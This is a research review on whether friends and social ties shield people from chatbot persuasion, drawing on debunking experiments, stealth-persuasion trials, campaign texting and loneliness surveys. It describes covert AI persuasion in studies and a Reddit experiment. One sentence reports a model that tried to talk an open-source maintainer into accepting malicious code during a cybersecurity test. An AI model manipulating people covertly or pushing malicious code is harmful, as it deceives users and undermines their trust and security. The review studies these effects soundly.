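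Finally, participants faced the chatbot alone and gave their second rating immediately afterwards. Outside the experiment, the man with the election claim could have messaged his friend halfway through to ask whether the observers really went home at ten. An experiment could allow this quite easily by randomly assigning some participants to message a friend before the final rating, others to message a stranger, and the rest to wait for the same length of time. None of the experiments described here did this, so they measured a chatbot's effects when nobody else had a chance to answer its claims.

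## Direct tests of who resists a chatbot

Costello and colleagues came closest to a direct test of embeddedness in *Just the Facts*, their experiments on debunking conspiracy theories. The chatbot was somewhat less persuasive when more of the people close to a participant agreed with the theory, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Conspiracy theories that friends believe

Suppose a woman thinks the moon landings were staged, and both her brothers have told her they agree. In the second of the paper's two experiments, she would have first described the theory and what had convinced her of it. A language model condensed each answer into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 to 100. The analysis left out anyone who gave a rating below 50.

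Next, participants answered the question about embeddedness, using the slider described earlier. A computer then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in a conversation with 336 people and in a single tailored message to 364 others. The remaining 203 had an unrelated chat.

The average effect was the 13 points mentioned earlier for the conversation and about 10 points for the single message. The table shows how these effects varied with how embedded the belief was.

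| Embeddedness of the belief | Effect of the conversation | Effect of the single message |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 14.3 points | 13.3 points |
| One standard deviation above average | 10.7 points | 6.0 points |
| Most embedded quarter | 7.3 points | 3.9 points |

The first two rows come from a model that fits a straight line to everyone's answers. The last row covers only the 229 people who set the slider at 80 or higher.

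For each standard deviation increase in embeddedness (27.4 points on the slider), the conversation's effect was 1.81 points smaller. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.84 points smaller to 1.21 points larger, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that embeddedness protected these beliefs. The conversation still lowered belief by 7.3 points in the most embedded quarter, so having friends who agree doesn't make a belief immune to persuasion.

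That is well below 13, though, and the 13 includes the most embedded quarter. The effect on everyone else must have been around 15 points. The gap is therefore about 8 points, with a margin of error of roughly 5 or 6 points either way. On its own, this gap would be hard to attribute to chance. But Costello and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance, and they could have divided the slider into groups in many ways. The straight-line model, which uses everyone's answers, gives much weaker evidence of protection.

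Embeddedness did weaken the effect of the single message, by 3.67 points per standard deviation (95% interval 0.83 to 6.51). Perhaps a chatbot in conversation, unlike a single message, can answer the objections people have picked up from those close to them. It is just as possible that embeddedness gives the same modest protection against both, and that only one estimate reached statistical significance by chance. The two estimates did not differ significantly, and the researchers tested about a dozen traits, so one result like this is not very surprising.

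In the control group, which had an unrelated chat, people whose beliefs were one standard deviation more embedded gave second ratings about 3.4 points higher than others who had started at the same level. Among those who had the debunking conversation, the difference was about 5.2 points. Without a control group, all 5.2 points would have looked like resistance to the chatbot, when about two-thirds of the difference appeared without any attempt at persuasion.

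### What the result can rule out

The paper doesn't say how strong the protection would have had to be for this test to detect it, but the confidence interval allows a rough calculation. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so the standard error is about 6.05 ÷ 3.92 = 1.54. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

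(1.96 + 0.84) × 1.54 ≈ 4.3 points per standard deviation

This is a third of the conversation's average effect. If embeddedness protected people that strongly, the conversation would lower belief by about 17.5 points in people one standard deviation below average in embeddedness and by about 9 points in people one standard deviation above. The experiment could therefore reliably detect protection only if the effect roughly halved between those two levels. To detect a difference of 1 point per standard deviation, the conversation and control groups would need about 10,000 people, nearly 19 times the 539 they had.

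Costello and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of 0.15, meaning that their data were nearly seven times as likely if embeddedness made no difference as under the alternative hypothesis. That result depends on the alternative they chose, which gave about even odds that one standard deviation of embeddedness would change the chatbot's effect by more than 13 points, enough to cancel or double it. Hardly anyone would expect a change that large. If the alternative had instead mostly allowed for changes of a few points (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3), the Bayes factor would have been about 0.7, which barely favours either hypothesis. The 0.7 figure, like the power calculation, is not in the paper.

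An experiment of this size can easily miss a real moderator, as the results for trust in AI show. Before describing their theory, participants rated how much they trusted new AI technologies such as ChatGPT. In this experiment alone, each standard deviation of trust made the conversation's effect 1.92 points larger, with an interval that included zero and a Bayes factor of 0.16. The figures for embeddedness are almost the same, but in the opposite direction. The team had asked the same question about trust in two experiments published in 2024, and when they combined all three, with 2,594 people, trust clearly mattered. They asked about embeddedness in only one experiment, so they couldn't combine results for it.

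A single sample can also show a moderating effect that isn't real. In the same experiment, the conversation lowered women's belief by 17.3 points and men's by 8.9, and the difference remained significant after correction for the number of traits tested. It did not appear in the paper's other experiment or in either of the 2024 experiments, and the researchers don't interpret it. If the gap in the most embedded quarter of participants is real, it should appear again in a new sample.

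### The slider measures agreement, not friendship

The slider measures how socially embedded a belief is, not how socially embedded the person is. Someone with many friends would score zero if none of them had ever mentioned the moon landings.

The slider's labels make it hard to interpret even as a measure of agreement. They ran from none of the people close to the participant having agreed to all of them having agreed, with "1–2 of them" in between. Someone whose only close friend shares his theory could reasonably choose either "1–2 of them" or "all of them", and no label fits someone with twenty close friends, half of whom agree. The most embedded quarter could therefore include both people with many believers close to them and people with almost no one close to them.

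The chatbot was also correcting false beliefs, so any protection would have helped people keep those false beliefs. Friends might protect someone better when that person's belief is true, because they would have accurate information to offer. An experiment could test this by asking the same question about a true belief, having the chatbot argue against it, and correcting the chatbot's claims afterwards.

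The second rating came too early to show how friends respond, but the 2024 experiments included a follow-up survey after two months. The effect had persisted without substantive change, unlike the effects of most political conversations with chatbots. In the simple model described earlier, if a participant's friends all held the old belief, only 17% of the effect would remain after eight weeks with a weekly weight of 0.2, and about 66% with a weight of 0.05. So these participants' friends probably did not pull them strongly back toward their old beliefs. But the 2024 experiments did not include the embeddedness question, and many participants may have had friends who doubted the theory or never talked about it.

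### Arguments people had already heard

Friends who disagree with someone can supply arguments before a chatbot does. If the woman's neighbour had already explained to her why the flag on the moon seemed to wave, a chatbot that repeated the explanation might add less. Participants in *Just the Facts* rated how much they agreed that they had heard many arguments against their belief and that they had discussed it with people who disagreed. Costello and colleagues averaged the two ratings.

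This measure of earlier exposure made almost no difference to the chatbot's effect. Each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with an effect 0.71 points smaller (interval from 3.47 points smaller to 2.06 points larger). The researchers suggest that the arguments people meet on their own are usually generic and scattered, whereas the chatbot addressed each person's own reasons. They also note that the questions measured how much counterargument people remembered, not its quality or whether the chatbot used the same points.

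People who said the opposing arguments they had heard were weak did resist the chatbot more. The conversation lowered belief by 9.4 points for people who rated those arguments one standard deviation weaker than average, and by 16.4 points for people who rated them one standard deviation stronger. The difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. It also has several possible explanations. Bad arguments from friends could have made people dismissive of better ones, or some people may call every opposing argument weak. Some theories may be closer to the truth than others, so the arguments against them really are weaker.

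None of this shows whether arguments from friends protect someone against a misleading chatbot. A person who has heard the case against a false belief may still need a chatbot to make it convincing. Protection depends on whether a person who has heard the case for a true belief can use it to answer a chatbot that disputes it, and nobody has tested this with arguments that came from friends.

### Facts, warmth and the privacy of the chat

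The first experiment in *Just the Facts*, which had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4, tested what made the debunking conversations work. It compared the original conversation with versions that each changed one feature. The table shows six of the eight versions. The other two changed how the researchers measured belief and made no detectable difference.

| Version | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
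| Original conversation | 10.9 points |
| Chatbot told to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 points |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| Researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Researchers disclosed that the chatbot would try to change people's minds | 9.1 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

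Removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The other comparisons would have missed most differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the original effect, so some of the other features could still matter. This experiment also had no unrelated chat for comparison, so the figures probably include a point or so of ordinary drift.

These results bear on two ideas about why a private chat might escape the influence of friends. One is that a chatbot persuades by being warm and patient, as a friend might. When the researchers told it to inform people, it made much less effort to build rapport, yet belief fell just as far. The other is that people concede more easily when conceding won't embarrass them. Presenting the exchange as a debate should make conceding harder, but it had no detectable effect. However, people were debating a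 machine with nobody else watching, which isn't much like conceding a point in front of people they know.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be as effective as the chatbot if they could supply comparable evidence. But the chatbot made about 26 factual claims in each original conversation and about 18 in the short version, and few people could do that for whichever theory a friend or relative happened to bring up.

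### Trust in AI

In the three experiments combined, the debunking conversation was less effective among people who trusted AI less, but it still substantially reduced their belief. Each step up the seven-point trust scale was associated with a further 2.13-point drop in belief, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 1.09 to 3.16. The conversation lowered belief by 10.7 points at one standard deviation below average trust and by 17.4 points at one standard deviation above.

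The researchers did not randomise trust, so something else about the more trusting participants could explain the difference. Friends could also influence trust. Someone whose friends regularly catch chatbots making things up may start a conversation more warily than someone whose friends use them for everything. If so, friends could make a person harder or easier to persuade, depending on what those friends think of AI, and asking how many friends the person has would not reveal which. The researchers did not ask what participants' friends thought of chatbots.

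### Sociable and agreeable people

In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each talked with one of four language models once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting dataset of 3,080 conversations in *Talk2AI*. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) used it to look for traits associated with a change of opinion in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*.

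In each conversation, the participant sent ten messages and received ten replies. Afterwards, participants rated how strongly they held their original view and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. People who trusted language models more reported more change, as did people who were more agreeable, more extraverted or more inclined to enjoy hard thinking. But most participants' conviction stayed close to its initial level over the four weeks, and those who began highly convinced rarely became much less convinced.

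Extraverted people probably have more friends on average, so this finding counts slightly against the idea that a busy social life makes people resistant. The evidence is weak because Carrillo and colleagues relied on people's own accounts of how much they had changed. They caution that these accounts reflect a sense of having been influenced more than a stable change of belief. Agreeable people may also be readier to tell a researcher that a conversation affected them. The study describes no control conversation, so it can't show how much the models changed anyone's opinion, and its evidence doesn't justify the "only" in its title.

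The interface may have encouraged resistance too. In the first three rounds, it offered participants ready-made openings for their replies, including one for telling the model it was incorrect. The sample also consists of persistent people, since the researchers invited 2,545 adults and only 814 completed all four conversations.

Carrillo and colleagues recorded the size of each participant's household but don't single it out as an important trait. Household size is a poor measure of embeddedness, though, since a student may barely know her four flatmates, and a widower living alone may see his daughter every day.

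*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) does not support the finding on extraversion. Its extraverted and introverted chatbots changed people's opinions by practically the same amount, and it found no significant correlations between personality and opinion change. Participants thought a chatbot was more persuasive when it shared their view, but their impressions were a poor guide to how much it changed their opinions. This is another reason to be careful with people's own reports of being influenced.

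In their comparison of chatbots with expert human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also divided participants in 14 ways, which gave 49 groups. AI was significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders in 45 of them. Something could still protect people, because the test measured AI's lead over human persuaders rather than its effect compared with a neutral chat. For example, if having friends halved the effect of every persuader, a chatbot might move someone by 7 points instead of 14 and a debater by 4 instead of 8, and the chatbot would still be ahead.

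Hackenburg and colleagues examined demographic, political and psychological traits, but their article mentions no measure of participants' friendships. Apart from people's initial attitudes, only knowledge of the issue significantly changed AI's lead. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. Someone with well-informed friends may know more about an issue, but we can't tell from the study where participants' knowledge came from.

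### Warnings before the conversation

The best-tested protection so far is the short warning about chatbots described earlier, which doesn't involve other people. Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom read the warning. In the first, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of fifteen political questions, such as whether the country would have fewer problems with more emphasis on traditional family ties. Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%).

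This conflicts less than it seems to with *Just the Facts*, in which disclosing the chatbot's aim had no detectable effect. Only 132 people received the disclosure, and the conversation kept an estimated 84% of its effect, with an interval from 49% to 125%. The data are therefore easily compatible with a reduction of a quarter and only just compatible with a reduction of half.

The two texts also differed in content. The disclosure told people that the chatbot would try to change their minds. The warning added that chatbots can be wrong and may select evidence to favour one side. In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand also told some people which side the chatbot would argue for, but this had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. Perhaps knowing that an argument may be one-sided helps people more than knowing its aim. Alternatively, warnings may work better for political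 attitudes than for factual beliefs, a possibility Orchinik and Rand leave open. An experiment that tested both texts before both kinds of conversation could settle this.

The warning did not significantly lower people's general trust in AI, which fell by 0.83 points on a 100-point scale. The warning seems to have made people more careful in that one conversation without changing their view of AI as a whole.

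A friend could give the same warning, and it might work better coming from someone the person trusts. But the participants read theirs just before the conversation, and a friend's warning might have less effect by the time the person next opens the app. A friend can give a warning without knowing what the chatbot will say, whereas she can correct a claim only if the person tells her about it afterwards.

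The warning reduced attitude change by about 2 points. If a one-standard-deviation increase in embeddedness gave as much protection, *Just the Facts* would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it, so the study could have missed a useful effect.

### A sceptical companion in the chat

In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had a chatbot try to persuade each of 480 people in Japan to eat regular or balanced meals. For three-quarters of the participants, a second chatbot called Yuu joined the conversation, as if it too were there to be persuaded. Yuu always started out doubtful. In two conditions it switched to agreeing in the third of five turns, and in another it stayed doubtful to the end.

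When Yuu, a second program in the conversation, remained doubtful, people's attitudes changed 0.36 points less on a five-point scale than when they talked to the persuader alone. This is the closest anyone has come to repeating Asch's experiment with a dissenting partner in a conversation with an AI persuader.

Looking back over the conversation, participants rated their own acceptance as rising sharply in the same turn that Yuu was persuaded. But their attitudes did not change significantly more than those of people without a companion. The sceptical companion did more to prevent persuasion than the persuaded one did to increase it.

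Getting to know Yuu also mattered. In some conditions, participants first had a five-turn chat with it about exercise, sleep or cleaning. When Yuu was later persuaded, these participants changed their attitudes by 0.43 points more than those who hadn't chatted with it. If such a short chat makes a difference, years of friendship might make a much larger one. But every participant who met the doubtful Yuu had chatted with it beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether people are also more influenced by a sceptic they know.

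The procedure may have exaggerated the companion's influence. Before the conversation, participants had to practise judging whether an agent had been persuaded, and pass a test on it, which drew their attention to what the researchers were varying. The scale compared how people currently ate with how they would like to eat, so it mixed habits with intentions. The advice was also good advice that most people already favour, to eat well, and the doubtful companion made people less receptive to it.

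The experiment suggests that the friend from the polling station would help the man with the election claim by joining the chat and raising doubts as the claims arrive. It provides much less evidence about the effect of an absent friend. It also suggests a risk that whoever runs a persuasive chatbot could add companions that agree with it, and the user might take their agreement as evidence.

### How people explained their resistance

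Wardle and colleagues draw on an analysis that used statistical modelling and close reading to study transcripts of the chatbot conversations in the 2024 debunking experiments. Resistance was central among the participants most invested in their theory. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive, and one told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows". Seeing it as naive gave them a reason to discount whatever it said without having to rebut its evidence claim by claim.

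The belief ratings fit this account fairly well. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the conversation lowered belief by 9.8 points among people who said their theory was very important to how they saw the world, and by 14.7 points among everyone else. The trend by importance wasn't significant in that experiment, but it was in the larger of the 2024 experiments. A theory may become important to someone partly because their friends talk about it, though it could also be important to someone who has never mentioned it to anyone.

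Wardle and colleagues argue that, before the conversation, researchers should find out what people think a chatbot is and whose interests they think it serves. One person may see it as an expert that has read everything, and another as a mouthpiece for a company. Some of these ideas presumably come from friends and family.

Costello and colleagues asked participants in their first experiment to explain their reactions. People whose belief had fallen mostly credited the chatbot's facts and logic. Those whose belief hadn't fallen complained of too little depth or evidence, or said that the chatbot was biased or untrustworthy. None of the reasons the researchers highlight involve friends, but they had asked why people "did not find the AI's comments to be persuasive", which invites an answer about the comments. Someone who held on to a belief because her brothers share it might not think to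 mention them, or might not know that they were the reason. The transcripts from 2024 are public, so researchers could at least count how often people mentioned friends or relatives while arguing with the chatbot, and check whether those who did were harder to persuade.

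## Field experiments and real campaigns

So far, chatbots have changed people's views and behaviour much less in everyday use than in experiments where researchers pay people to have a persuasive conversation with one. Most people outside these experiments never have such a conversation, or have only a small part of one, so the weaker effect is not necessarily due to their friends and relatives.

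### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) reports an experiment that randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the participant's earlier view without saying so. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation openly devoted to changing their minds.

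Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a policy question with two possible answers, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The stealth effect could well be zero. If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error would be about 0.09 standard deviations either way, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's initial attitudes. Even the top of the resulting range, about 0.12, is only a third of the effect of the overt conversation.

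The interpretation of the small effect depends on how often the policy came up. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may go eight weeks without mentioning economic policy. If a stealthy argument worked as well as the overt conversation, it would have to reach only about 9% of participants to produce the average effect of 0.034. A weak argument that reached everyone could produce the same average.

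Kalla's stealthy chatbot may have given participants few arguments, or short ones. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found, in an experiment with British participants, that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent cut its effect from 12.6 points to 6.3. Each argument should therefore persuade more when the persuasion is hidden, as long as people don't notice it. Yet Kalla's stealthy chatbot had about a tenth of the effect of the overt one. A chatbot that is supposed to be helping with a tax form can't make dozens of claims about economic policy without people noticing that it is trying to persuade them.

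The timing also favoured the overt conversation, which came at the end, when some of the stealthy arguments may have been weeks old. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, more than half of a conversation's effect had disappeared after a month.

The researchers assigned people at random, so those who had the overt conversation had about as many friends, on average, as those who met the stealthy arguments. Having friends therefore can't by itself explain why one group moved ten times as far as the other. Friends could have contributed to the gap by talking people out of the stealthy arguments over the eight weeks, but only if the subject came up in conversation, and a user who hasn't noticed an argument has little reason to mention it.

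### Conversations without payment

Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, tested whether chatbots could change how people behave on Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities with their own moderators. Between August 2023 and April 2024, they messaged users in seven communities who had posted comments that moderators had removed and a classifier had rated as toxic. They invited these users to talk to a chatbot about how they acted online, and offered no payment.

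Of the 7,393 people invited, 893 (12%) agreed. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot or to a control group that received no further messages. This produced 553 conversations, in which the median user sent three messages.

The first chatbots asked people why they had written the removed comment. Users often became defensive. Of the conversations in which they replied, 29% included hostility and 12% included some reflection on their own behaviour. The researchers then made the chatbot more casual and had it ask broader questions, such as what makes an online conversation productive. Hostility fell to 11% and reflection rose to 34%. But this version's gentler invitation attracted only 9% of those invited, compared with 20% for the blunter one.

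Some users thanked the chatbot and promised to do better. Over the four weeks after the removed comment, though, the researchers found no significant difference between people assigned to a chatbot and the control group in how toxic their comments were, whether moderators removed any further comments or, for the later participants, whether Reddit suspended the account.

Foote and colleagues consider it plausible that the people who had good conversations seldom posted toxic comments anyway, which would leave little to improve. People with a more toxic record did have more hostile conversations. Other participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, or been sincere but slipped back into old habits. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are much weaker than current models. They also had to change a habit for a month, which is harder than getting people to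 act once within minutes, as in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Relationships could have made some users harder to persuade, but this would hardly have protected them, since it would have preserved the behaviour that moderators wanted to stop. Some users said that hostility was part of online culture, and one had learned while growing up that anyone who doesn't push back is losing. One version of the chatbot cited the community's rules as a form of social pressure, but users often found this condescending. Foote and colleagues suspect that such reminders work better face to face.

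In *The Sound of Persuasion*, a study published in *PNAS*, AI agents talked by phone with 4,300 Americans and tried to change their views on a political topic. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of the experiment, describes calls of two or three minutes about defence spending or aid to the poor. GPT-4o asked for the participant's opinion and then gave several arguments for the opposite one.

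People's answers moved towards the AI's side on average, with a larger shift on defence. Whether the voice sounded male or female made no significant difference. Women changed their answers more than men did, as they had in one of the debunking experiments in *Just the Facts*. Some of the average shift may be regression to the mean. Participants also knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI and had agreed to take part. So the experiment shows that spoken arguments can work in a short call, but not how many people would stay on the line if a campaign called them unexpectedly.

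AI has also persuaded people who were not paid and did not know they were in an experiment. In 2025, it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Gülen (2025) reports in *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI’s quiet power to persuade* that the AI comments changed minds more often than people's comments did. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the persuasive tactics used in the experiment, which the researchers discontinued. These users had asked for counterarguments, so the AI already had their attention. The exchange was also public, so anyone who knew the AI was wrong could have replied.

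### Campaign texts and covert operations

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, some campaigns used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems loaded with campaign-approved material. They can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used one, though he called himself "personally pretty against AI". NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the texting business expected AI to bring a revolution, while others thought political texts were annoying whether a person or a chatbot wrote them.

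One campaign's results suggest that the main difficulty is getting voters to reply. The campaign told CBS News that 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded to the chatbot, and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more (cited in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). At those rates, if the campaign texted 100,000 voters, about 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would stay that long. Even if the chatbot moved everyone who replied by 10 points, the average change among all 100,000 would be 0.17 points.

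A response rate can't show how persuasive the chatbot was to people who answered, or why others didn't answer. Some people may have been out with friends, but others will have taken the message for spam or never read texts from unknown numbers.

Tadepalli also looks for an effect in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. If the advertisements had worked, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

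This is weak evidence, because polls are wrong for many reasons and a four-point error could hide a one-point benefit from the advertisements. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without them. An advertisement made with AI also can't answer a viewer's objections as a chatbot can.

Covert influence operations also seem to have fared badly. OpenAI's first report on such operations described five that had used its models. Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. However, the report dates from 2024, and the operations investigators catch may be clumsier than those they miss.

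*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists more recent cases, including extremist groups that use AI to scale up recruitment. The institute cautions that such cases do not show how effective the influence is. Most also involve public posts or false identities, and a post that nobody reads is little evidence of what the same model could do in a long private chat.

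### Attention as the limit

Simon and Tadepalli explain the contrast between experiments and campaigns in much the same way. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, says that persuasiveness is the "easy" part and that getting someone's attention is harder.

Tadepalli adds that experiments make persuasion easy in several ways. Participants have volunteered for a long conversation full of information, which suggests that they don't hold the belief very strongly, and they trust the AI as a source by default. A canvasser on a doorstep has none of these advantages. By this argument, a chatbot that outperforms an elite debater does so under conditions that are rare outside a study.

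Evidence on costs supports the same conclusion. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, takes $48 to $75 with a language model and about $100 with traditional methods. Generating the chatbot's messages costs almost nothing, but the total falls by only a quarter to a half because the campaign still has to find people who will listen.

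Voters who notice that a campaign is trying to persuade them or is using AI may also turn against the campaign, not just ignore its message. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch tested how people in the United States and the United Kingdom judge political outreach, and report that people viewed it more negatively when it tried to persuade and when it used AI.

Stanford HAI, a research institute, has argued that a small effect matters if it reaches enough people. It was discussing an earlier study of AI-written messages, which moved readers by a few points out of 100. If Kalla's estimate of 1 percentage point is right, a chatbot that promoted a policy to 20 million users in one country, half of them opposed, would win over about 100,000 opponents. That could decide a close vote. But the true effect may be zero, and only someone who controls a widely used chatbot could attempt this, not a campaign that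 can only send texts.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues that slight nudges, such as choosing which facts to present, can add up to considerable influence. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) suggests that routine conversations might have a similar cumulative effect but says this is unclear.

Kalla's experiment tested this idea directly for one policy and found very little accumulated effect after eight weeks. The effect might be larger after a few years. If each eight weeks added 0.034 standard deviations and nothing faded, the shift after a year would be about 0.22, or three-fifths of the effect of the overt conversation. If only 40% of the accumulated shift survived each further eight weeks, it would never exceed 0.06. How fast the shift fades therefore matters more here than how long the persuasion lasts, and friends could be one reason it fades. An experiment on a single policy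 also can't rule out a slower change in someone's general outlook, caused by the same slant on hundreds of subjects.

The strongest reply to the attention argument is that many people now go to chatbots for political information on their own. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by CITP, a research centre at Princeton University, reports that ChatGPT's answers to election questions depended on who was asking. In the last days before the midterms, the centre had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same questions from their own accounts, including a request for voting advice, with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations switched on and off.

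A person who asks a chatbot how to vote has already given it attention that a campaign text can't get. The man in the running example did this when he asked about the council election, so we can infer almost nothing about him from a 1.7% response rate. Kalla's participants also gave the chatbot their attention, for weeks, but not necessarily on the subject it was trying to persuade them about. Chatbots may most often get the chance to influence political views when someone raises a political question and wants an answer. This case falls between a stealthy aside and an overt debate, and the experiments described here provide little evidence about it.

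A persuader does not always need to convince many people. The AI Security Institute describes an incident in the summer of 2026 in which a model tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code during a cybersecurity test. Maintainers have to read and answer strangers' submissions as part of their job, so a low average response rate does not protect them, but a colleague who also reviews the code might.

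### Why weak effects don't show that friends protect people

Friends could reduce how many people encounter an argument, how much it persuades them or how much of the change lasts, but other factors could have the same effects. The invented figures below all produce Kalla's average of 0.034 standard deviations.

| Possible explanation | People who meet the argument | Immediate effect | Share left at the end |
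|---|---|---|---|
| The topic rarely comes up | 9.4% | 0.36 | 100% |
| Stealthy arguments are weak | 100% | 0.034 | 100% |
| The topic is uncommon and people forget | 25% | 0.36 | 38% |
| The topic is uncommon and friends talk people round | 25% | 0.36 | 38% |
| The topic is fairly common, friends have supplied counterarguments, and people forget | 50% | 0.18 | 38% |

A survey at the end can't distinguish these cases. The third and fourth are identical in every column, just as forgetting and friends' influence looked the same in the averaging model.

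The other evidence has the same gap. Most Reddit users declined the invitation, and those who accepted talked briefly with an old model about a habit that is hard to change. Most voters did not answer the campaign's texts. The influence operations had hardly any audience. Each failure has an ordinary explanation that would apply equally to socially isolated people.

Friends may still offer protection if people ignore a campaign's chatbot because they have better company. To test this, researchers could measure people's friendships first, send everyone the same invitation, and see whether those with more friends are less likely to accept. They would still have to account for age, working hours and dislike of unknown phone numbers.

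To test whether friends weaken the effect of the argument itself, the researchers would need more control over exposure. They would have to record each time the chatbot raised the subject, and ask for people's views soon afterwards as well as weeks later. They could then tell from the record whether exposure was low, and from the early answers whether the arguments were weak. To distinguish the effect of friends from forgetting, they could randomly assign some participants to discuss the policy during the following week with a friend who had not encountered the same arguments, and others to discuss something else.

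Such a study should use a persuasive conversation in which every participant takes part. Suppose friends halve the effect for the better-connected half of participants. If the average effect were as small as Kalla's stealth effect, an experiment would need between 90,000 and 240,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two halves, depending on how well people's initial answers predict their later ones. If the effect were as large as that of the overt conversation, between 800 and 2,200 people would be enough. An experiment the size of Kalla's could therefore test whether friends protect people from an overt conversation, but would almost certainly miss any protection from stealth persuasion.

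## Surveys, long trials and case reports on loneliness and chatbot use

If friends protect people partly by leaving them less time for chatbots, people who lack company should use chatbots more. Several research teams have followed users for weeks or months to test this and to see whether chatbot use weakens friendships. People who feel disconnected seem to turn to chatbots for company, and in the largest experiment, daily personal conversations with a chatbot left people lonelier. But none of these long studies measured persuasion. Lonely people don't necessarily depend on chatbots, and those who do may not change their opinions as a result.

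### Who turns to chatbots for company

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one of four surveys, and 979 answered all of them. Each survey asked how often in the previous four months people had turned to a chatbot for company, regular conversation or advice about their lives. In each survey, 26% to 30% had done so.

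People who felt less socially connected in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next. Folk and Dunn found this with a broad measure of social connection, and Hedrih reports the same pattern for a single question about emotional isolation. This fits the idea that company keeps people away from chatbots, and it is better evidence than a single survey because the loneliness came first. Still, something else, such as a period of depression, could cause both the feeling of disconnection and the later chatbot use.

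One result counts slightly against the idea. People who had been through a breakup felt less connected four months later but didn't use chatbots more, even though losing a partner is about as clear a loss of company as a survey can record. Perhaps too few participants had a breakup for the effect to show, or perhaps their friends gave them extra support.

Having fewer ties may also change what people use a chatbot for without changing how much they use it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a site where people talk with invented characters. Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using the site, and more willing to tell the chatbot personal things. But network size was unrelated to how intensively people used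 the site overall.

Even the link with companionship was weak. Network size, age, gender and the other traits in the analysis together accounted for only about 3% of the variation in who gave companionship as their main reason. Single people were less likely than others to give this reason. Among participants who shared their chat histories, network size did not predict how many of their conversations were about companionship. But the survey included only Character.AI users, so it left out anyone whose friends had kept them off the site.

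The relevant measure for persuasion is how long people talk with a chatbot about subjects on which it might change their minds. Someone with many friends may never want a chatbot's company and still ask it about the news every evening. Neither survey measured time spent on such subjects, so they are much better evidence for the prediction that lonely people seek company from chatbots than for the idea that lonely people hear more of a chatbot's arguments.

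### Whether chatbot use weakens ties

Results in the other direction depend on how researchers measure loneliness. When participants in the 12-month study increased their social use of chatbots, they later reported more emotional isolation on the single question, but the broader measure showed no significant loss of connection. Chatbot use may affect a passing feeling more than it affects relationships, or one of the two results may be due to chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

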